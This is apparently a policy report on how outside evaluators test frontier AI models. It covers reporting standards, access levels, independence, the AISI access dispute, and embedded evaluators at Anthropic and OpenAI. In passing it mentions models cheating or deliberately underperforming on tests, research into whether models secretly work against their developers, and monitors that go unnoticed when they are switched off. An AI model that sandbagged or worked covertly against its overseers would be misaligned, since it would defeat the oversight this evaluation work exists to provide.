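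How often to repeat the assessments depends on the pace of progress, which they also measure. If the time horizon of a company's models doubles every four months, it almost triples in the six months between assessments. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and the horizon's growth speeds up equally, the horizon grows about sevenfold in that time. To keep growth between assessments below threefold, the evaluator would then have to return about every three months. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so full studies on that schedule would leave almost no time for anything else. It would be more practical to do a short update each quarter, covering new internal models, new permissions and incidents, and a full assessment once or twice a year and whenever an update shows a large change.

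## Report a result so that others can judge it

Most readers see only the report of an assessment, not the transcripts, logs and interviews behind it, and a short report can omit nearly every choice the evaluator made. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can write code to exploit software flaws, then publishes one sentence: "The model failed all 20 tasks." A company could easily read this as proof that the model can't hack. The table lists the information missing from that sentence, and readers can check any report against the same list.

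| A report should give | What "failed all 20 tasks" leaves open |
|---|---|
| The claim | Did the evaluator want to find the most the model can do, compare it with another model or test its safeguards? |
| The exact system | Which version was it, and were its safeguards on? |
| The tasks | What did they require, and has a person ever solved them? |
| The harness | Which tools did the model have, and could it use the internet? |
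| The budget | How many tokens, and how much time and money, did each attempt get? |
| The number of runs | Did the model try each task once or ten times? |
| A human comparison | Would a beginner or an expert have solved the tasks? |
| The uncertainty | What share of similar tasks might the model still solve? |
| Checks for distortion | Did the model refuse, cheat or hold back? |
| What the evaluator withheld | Does the report omit results, or only dangerous details? |

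### Rewrite the result as a claim the evidence supports

The evaluator in this invented example goes back to her records and finds that two of the 20 tasks were impossible because a file was missing, and that the model refused three others. Only the other 15 failures are evidence about its ability. With no successes on 20 valid tasks, the model might still have been able to solve up to about 14% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. With 15 valid tasks, that limit rises to about 18%. She rewrites the result as follows.

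> In November 2026 we tested version 2.1 of the model, with its classifiers off, on 20 private tasks. Each task required writing working code to exploit a known flaw in server software. The model had a command line and standard hacking tools but no internet access. It made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. We excluded two impossible tasks and three that the model refused. The model solved none of the other 15. A typical apprentice security tester, with eight hours per task, solved six of them. If the 15 tasks are representative, the model could solve at most about 18% of similar tasks in five attempts with this set-up, at 95% confidence. We read all 75 transcripts and found no cheating. We also found no clear signs of deliberate underperformance, but we can't rule it out. The model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. We have withheld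 the tasks, but a second institute has them and got the same scores from our transcripts.

The headline can be much shorter if it keeps the conditions: "With this set-up, the model solved none of 15 valid tasks, while a typical apprentice solved six." This supports a claim that the model is worse than an apprentice at tasks of this kind under these conditions, but not that it can't hack, especially as a larger budget might have changed the result.

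The 18% limit applies to similar tasks in general, not to the 15 that the model attempted. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST's publication AI 800-3 makes the same distinction, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a wider population of similar ones.

### Compare the main guidance

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is the most detailed guide to what a published report should contain. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so a report on an automatically graded test with a human baseline has to meet 23. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. To get full credit on thresholds, for example, it must state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, justify them, and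 disclose whether the evaluator set them before the test.

STREAM also requires details that developers might prefer to leave out, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. Everything must be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in someone else's paper. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test clearly enough for readers to spot the flaws.

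NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models in general. NIST invited comments on an initial draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the international network's guidance in July still linked to the draft. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft covers how to set objectives, run the test and analyse the results. It calls for evaluators to document settings such as reasoning effort, and gives a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of how to compare agents fairly. That budget is about 1/200 of what AISI allows on The Last Ones, so it is better suited to comparing agents than to estimating the most an agent can do.

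*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft by researchers at Princeton, argues that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective from accuracy. Two models can both score 80% if one always solves the same 80% of the tasks and the other has an 80% chance of solving each one. An attacker who can retry would get much more from the second model, but a report that gives only the average score doesn't show this difference.

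The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guidance focuses on the records someone else would need to repeat the work. Evaluators should keep the full logs of the model and any autograder, along with the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether the published result was the best of two attempts or of fifty.

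OpenAI focuses more on agents and on how a score can mislead. It asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, which apparent successes they disqualified and why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. It doesn't ask for a human baseline or a confidence interval. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders report on its models, although most of this advice would make a flattering result harder to exaggerate.

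| Guidance | What it covers | Distinctive requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Findings that would prove the conclusion wrong | No separate item for cheating or evaluation awareness in its checklist |
| AI 800-2, by NIST | Automated benchmarks of language models | Documented settings and fixed budgets | Still a draft, and mainly about capabilities |
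| Best practice of the International Network | Existing automated tests | Complete logs and a record of discarded settings | Interpreting the results |
| Playbook by OpenAI | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | Effect of refusals and disqualified runs on the score | Human baselines and statistical uncertainty |

An evaluator can combine these documents for a capability test, but none of them is designed for propensity tests, which OpenAI and the network explicitly exclude. STREAM isn't sufficient for human trials, and the network excludes those too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on human trials, SP 2400-801, published on 24 November 2026 and open for comments until 22 February. According to the AI Security Institute, the network plans more guidance, with particular attention to agents.

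### State whether the test used the model or the product

Most evaluators send questions through a programming interface (API), which lets their software query the model directly. Most of the public uses a chat website, where the developer may add instructions, filters and web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether results from the API apply to the chat website, and vice versa. They took 401 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. Within one week, they put each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant three times in each of four conditions, collecting 4,812 responses.

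| Accuracy | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, without search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, without search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every case, and on SafetyBench it reversed which of the API and the website was more accurate. The differences between the two on BBQ were not statistically significant. Accuracy scores also did not show other differences. In the least consistent condition, the model changed its answer between runs on 21% of the questions. Only 4% of the web pages cited for a question were cited through both the API and the website.

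Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its data. Encarnación and colleagues write that website answers on SafetyBench without search were roughly half as likely to be correct, but their figure compares odds, not probabilities, and accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 85.9%. They also argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again, but the model refused only six times in the study, too few to show how often asking again would work. They tested one model without logging in, and neither benchmark measures dangerous skills such as hacking.

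Their main point still matters for dangerous capabilities, because a product can be safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. A filter may block an answer that the API would return, while a search tool may find a missing step the model doesn't know. An API test with the safeguards off can support a claim about what the model could do for an attacker who gets past them. Evaluators need to test the website itself to support a claim about what an ordinary customer can get from it.

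### Check whether two scores are comparable

Two developers can run different tests and publish the scores under the same benchmark name. OpenAI tested its o3 model with ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI made the questions open-ended, which it said was harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't follow the changes unless the developer documents them well.

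The question format can change a score substantially. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, it will get about a quarter of its guesses right and score about 55%. On an open-ended version, where guessing rarely works, it will score about 40%. If two developers each tested such a model but used different versions, a reader could mistake the 15-point gap for a difference in knowledge.

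The choice of comparison can also mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues report that companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors, and have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. These cases come from tests of general ability, but the same could happen in safety testing. Developers have also published results only for models with safeguards on. Such models may look much less dangerous than they would after a successful jailbreak.

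The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. The International Network warns that a host may let the model read less text at once, or store its weights less precisely to save money. It recommends trying a small set of questions first and investigating any large difference from published scores.

When an evaluator has to change a test, the safest course is to rerun older models on the new version, as METR did for many models when it expanded its task suite. Otherwise, readers can mistake the effect of the new test for a difference between the models.

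### Have someone else reproduce the result

Institutes that try to run the same test can also get different results. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the scores. That pilot covered subjects such as general knowledge and multilingual performance, so it doesn't show how closely institutes would agree on a long hacking task, where the harness and the budget matter far more.

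How much a second evaluator can learn depends on what she repeats. Rescoring the saved transcripts can expose a faulty autograder but not a poor harness. Running the same code on the same model can show whether the result was a fluke, but it will repeat any mistake in the tasks. Writing new tasks for the same claim is the most demanding check, and the only one that can show whether the conclusion depended on the original tasks.

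The two evaluators should agree beforehand on how close their results need to be. If an agent's true success rate is 30% and each evaluator runs it 20 times, their counts will differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time. One could report 4 successes and the other 8 without either making a mistake.

Access can be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a developer may have replaced or deactivated the version that the first evaluator tested. A report should therefore state how long that version will remain available to other evaluators.

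### Protect the test without hiding the evidence

Publishing test questions lets outsiders look for errors, but future models may train on them and score well from memory. One partial remedy is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in the test files. If a model can reproduce it, the files were probably in its training data. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

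Keeping the questions private protects them better. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data it keeps private, initially in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Specialists can contribute questions and see how leading models do on them, and developers can submit models and see how they compare.

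An evaluator who keeps test questions private usually still has to send them to the developer's servers to run the test, so the developer could keep a copy. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluations of proprietary systems, argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' private information. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes. An evaluator can reduce both problems by writing one set of questions and publishing a random half. Readers can then judge the quality of the questions, and a model that scores 80% on the public half but only 60% on the private half has probably seen the public questions.

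Details of a dangerous test can also help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators be open about an evaluation's purpose, methods and limits but withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. The AI Security Institute's summary gives successful jailbreaks and datasets on weapons or hacking as examples of what to withhold. STREAM lets evaluators black out the dangerous parts of a sample question if readers can still see how hard the question is.

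Each extra person who receives the details of a result makes it more likely that someone finds an error, but also that something leaks. Tiered disclosure therefore gives different groups different amounts of detail. For the exploit test, the public could get the rewritten result and a harmless sample task, while other government institutes could get all the tasks and transcripts. If the model found a new flaw in real software, only the model's developer, the software's maker and the security authorities might get the working code until a fix was available. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes something similar for the international network, with the British and American institutes sharing some kinds of information with the other members, withholding others and deciding case by case about the rest.

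STREAM proposes that developers give any details they can't make public to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. Readers need to know what the reviewer did, because "we reran the test and got similar results" is much stronger evidence than "we read the full report and have no objections". The report should also list what kinds of material it leaves out and why, because "some details omitted for security" could refer to a single step in a laboratory protocol or to every task on which the model succeeded.

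## Secure access, independence and staff

When a report leaves out its evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator who saw it. Calling the evaluator "independent" doesn't help them much, because an evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, a nonprofit may take no money from a developer and still need the developer's permission to see a model.

### Ask five questions about independence

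The table compares AISI, METR and a commercial auditor that a developer hires voluntarily. It shows who pays each evaluator, who grants access, who chooses the questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the developer can refuse the evaluator altogether.

| Question | AISI | METR | Hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Donors, though developers supply free access and tokens | The developer |
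| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the questions? | AISI, within the mission ministers set | METR, within a scope it agrees with the developer | The developer and the auditor, or a published standard |
| Who decides what to publish? | AISI, which also reports privately to developers and security agencies | METR, subject to the developer's redactions | Whoever the contract names |
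| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can hire someone else |

Public funding protects AISI from commercial pressure but doesn't give it any right of access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and free tokens. At $85 a run, ten runs of each of 100 tasks would cost $85,000 in tokens. METR could pay that out of the roughly $71 million it recently raised, so losing access would hurt it much more than losing the free tokens.

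Staff can have conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's study of the company while the study was under way. The co-author declined, and METR's updated policy would now require anyone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. The government-run AI Security Institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests.

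*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or vice versa. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

### Match the access to the claim

An evaluator's access to a model limits what she can conclude about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it and how long she has. It combines the first two into three access levels.

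| Level | What the evaluator gets | What she can establish | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning, and minimal information | That the model can do something dangerous, or that someone can get past its safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internals, such as activations or the probabilities it gives to each word, and substantial information | More precise estimates of ability, and weaknesses that take a targeted search to find | A model with a large jump in capability |
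| AL3 | All the internals, permission to train the model, and comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

One confirmed success at AL1 is enough to disprove the claim that a model can't attack a company network. If every attempt fails, testers with AL1 can't rule out that the model held back. The most effective remedy Taylor and colleagues found was to train the model on a correct example, which requires AL3. Testing at AL1 is still better than testing the public product, because the developer can supply a version without refusals or classifiers.

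The time evaluators have can matter as much as the kind of access they get. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 business days. AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, so it can't run them in less than a week, whatever else the developer provides.

Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. An outsider can work out some of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to words. If evaluators leaked a way past the classifiers, attackers could use it. Someone who assesses several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. For example, evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface that doesn't expose its weights. More ambitious tools, such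 as secure enclaves that let evaluators analyse data without seeing it, still don't work well for very large computations.

### Say how much assurance the conclusion carries

Even complete access to one model reveals little about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can provide.

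- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still less for granted, but it isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, which isn't feasible either, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

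Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the description of the monitoring and test the part the company shows her. At AAL-2, she might compare the description with server records and ask engineers whether it is true. That could expose an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's failure to run its biological weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations for eleven months. She would still need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had hidden some servers from her.

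Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They also want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse when those no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the system. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for assessments. That is a reason to compare their proposal with others, such as assessment by a government body.

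### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, although similar American bodies had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

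On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

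The White House then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't give a full list, so it's unclear from his statement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

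AISI clearly had deep access to OpenAI's models again by December, when it published its Zero Energy results. It planned to test other companies' models on the same network, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

The interruption was short, and AISI could start work on the new models soon after their release. But the main purpose of testing before release is to inform the decision to release, and tests that start afterwards cannot do that. The dispute also showed that AISI can lose access even if it has done nothing wrong and the developer is willing to cooperate, because the developer's government may object. A voluntary agreement gives AISI no way to appeal. Because the public may assume that a missing result means testing found no problems, an evaluator in this position should publish a list of the models it asked to test and the date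 it received each one.

### What the law requires

Unlike AISI, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. If a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, the EU AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

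The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involve. They match the three phrases to their own three access levels, which is their interpretation and not the Commission's. The Code also exempts developers that search for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the commitment.

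American requirements are newer and less complete. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between annual audits. A registry helps only if someone checks the auditors on it and can remove the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a body to do this, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

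Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so evaluators can't enforce it in court if a signatory turns them away.

Lawsuits can also produce evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over records that no evaluator has seen. But a lawsuit deals with harm that has already happened, and it may take years.

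### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR such access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR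 team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic's independent evaluators can therefore have very different rights, so readers need to know which tier a report's evaluator is in.

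OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has four assessors with narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures the company's own tests missed | One training run at first, with a second assessment of monitoring agreed in outline |
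| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Critics say this isn't the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

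Under Apollo's publication terms, if an engineer tells the team that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these conditions an essential part of the agreement.

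OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee can normally read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without asking first. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

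### Weigh access against dependence

Critics fear that an evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill will soften its findings. There is some evidence for this, as METR admits that it didn't contest every redaction in its report on four companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims. But METR also concluded in November that Anthropic's public report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Neither case settles the question, because outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided not to pursue.

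Critics also worry that evaluators lend developers credibility. The timing makes this worse, because a company can benefit from announcing an evaluator months before the evaluator has found anything. If Apollo's team started in mid-November, for example, its four months will end in March 2027. Until an evaluator publishes, outsiders can conclude from its presence only that the company agreed to let it in.

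Evaluators answer that working inside a company gives them evidence they couldn't get any other way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for working inside the company, but not for doing so only with the company's permission. An inspector with a legal right of entry could see the same evidence without depending on the company for another invitation.

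Developers cite trade secrets and security as reasons for restricting outside reviewers. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on. This conflict is hard to avoid because the same information can be commercially valuable and important for judging risk, as with the details Anthropic removed from METR's study.

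Secrecy can also make an outside report harder to check than a company's report on itself. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's own study of how AI speeds up its research contained richer data than METR's redacted study of Anthropic. The public can therefore check OpenAI's study for mistakes more easily, although METR's is better protected against self-interest.

METR has proposed terms that would reduce the problem. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators would disclose redactions and limits on access. An evaluator can also agree with the developer in advance that it may announce its withdrawal and explain why, so that the developer can't quietly drop it after it finds something embarrassing.

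### Compare evaluators with bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The inspectors do similar work but are in a much stronger position, because they work for the state and the bank can't choose or remove them. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

The teams also differ in size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell still prefers having the six to having none, but wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

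A listed company pays its financial auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it, but the company can't simply go without an audit. An unpaid evaluator such as METR has less reason to please the developer but may have no access next year. A law could combine the advantages of both by requiring the assessment, having a public body choose the assessor, and funding the work with a fee on all developers. This would be one of the alternative payment models that Brundage and colleagues want explored urgently.

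Governments could also do the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would be free of commercial pressure but would still face political pressure. The American centre has a small budget and a mandate to defend American companies abroad, and AISI lost access because of a decision in Washington. Using both public and private assessors would make it harder for any one company or government to block all scrutiny, provided that the assessors don't all need permission from the same source.

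### Find enough people

Legal access is little use without people who can interpret what they find. METR has roughly 35 staff, so if it placed six at each of five developers, only about five would be left to build new tests and do all its other work.

At one minute each, reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would take about 1,170 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work for a team of six. An evaluator who has AI agents do the reading, as the investigators of that attack did, should have people check a random sample of what the agents dismissed as well as what they flagged.

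Building tests takes even more skilled work. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI can reuse the network to test weaker models and study defences, but finding the limits of the best models already requires a harder test.

AISI competes with developers for the same specialists but pays less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They suggest that AISI also help other British firms become trusted evaluators, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already makes it cheaper for new evaluators to start, and people trained on it can move between organisations without learning a new system. But if everyone uses Inspect,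 a fault in it could affect all their results, so evaluators should occasionally repeat an important test with different tools.

### Protect what evaluators hold

Evaluators may hold working jailbreaks, models that do not refuse harmful requests, and confidential documents from several competing companies. This makes them attractive to thieves, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than the developers it assesses.

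Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use. Evaluators can have temporary accounts that expire automatically and give access only to the information their part of the work requires. Logs can record which files they opened, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room at the company. METR published its own approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. Using separate teams for separate developers would further reduce the risk that evaluators carry secrets from one developer to another.

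Some of these protections can undermine independence. Working on a company's laptops in its offices makes a leak less likely, but it may let the company see which records the evaluators search and whom they meet. A manager who notices that they have suddenly become interested in one server could prepare an explanation before anyone asks. The agreement should therefore state who may read the access logs and for what purpose. A security team with no part in the assessment could hold the logs and open them only if it suspects a leak.

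Evaluators also have to protect everyone else from the models they test, as AISI's July incident showed. An evaluator that wants deeper access should first have outside specialists attack its test systems. It should then fix the weaknesses they find and share the results with the developers whose models it will run.
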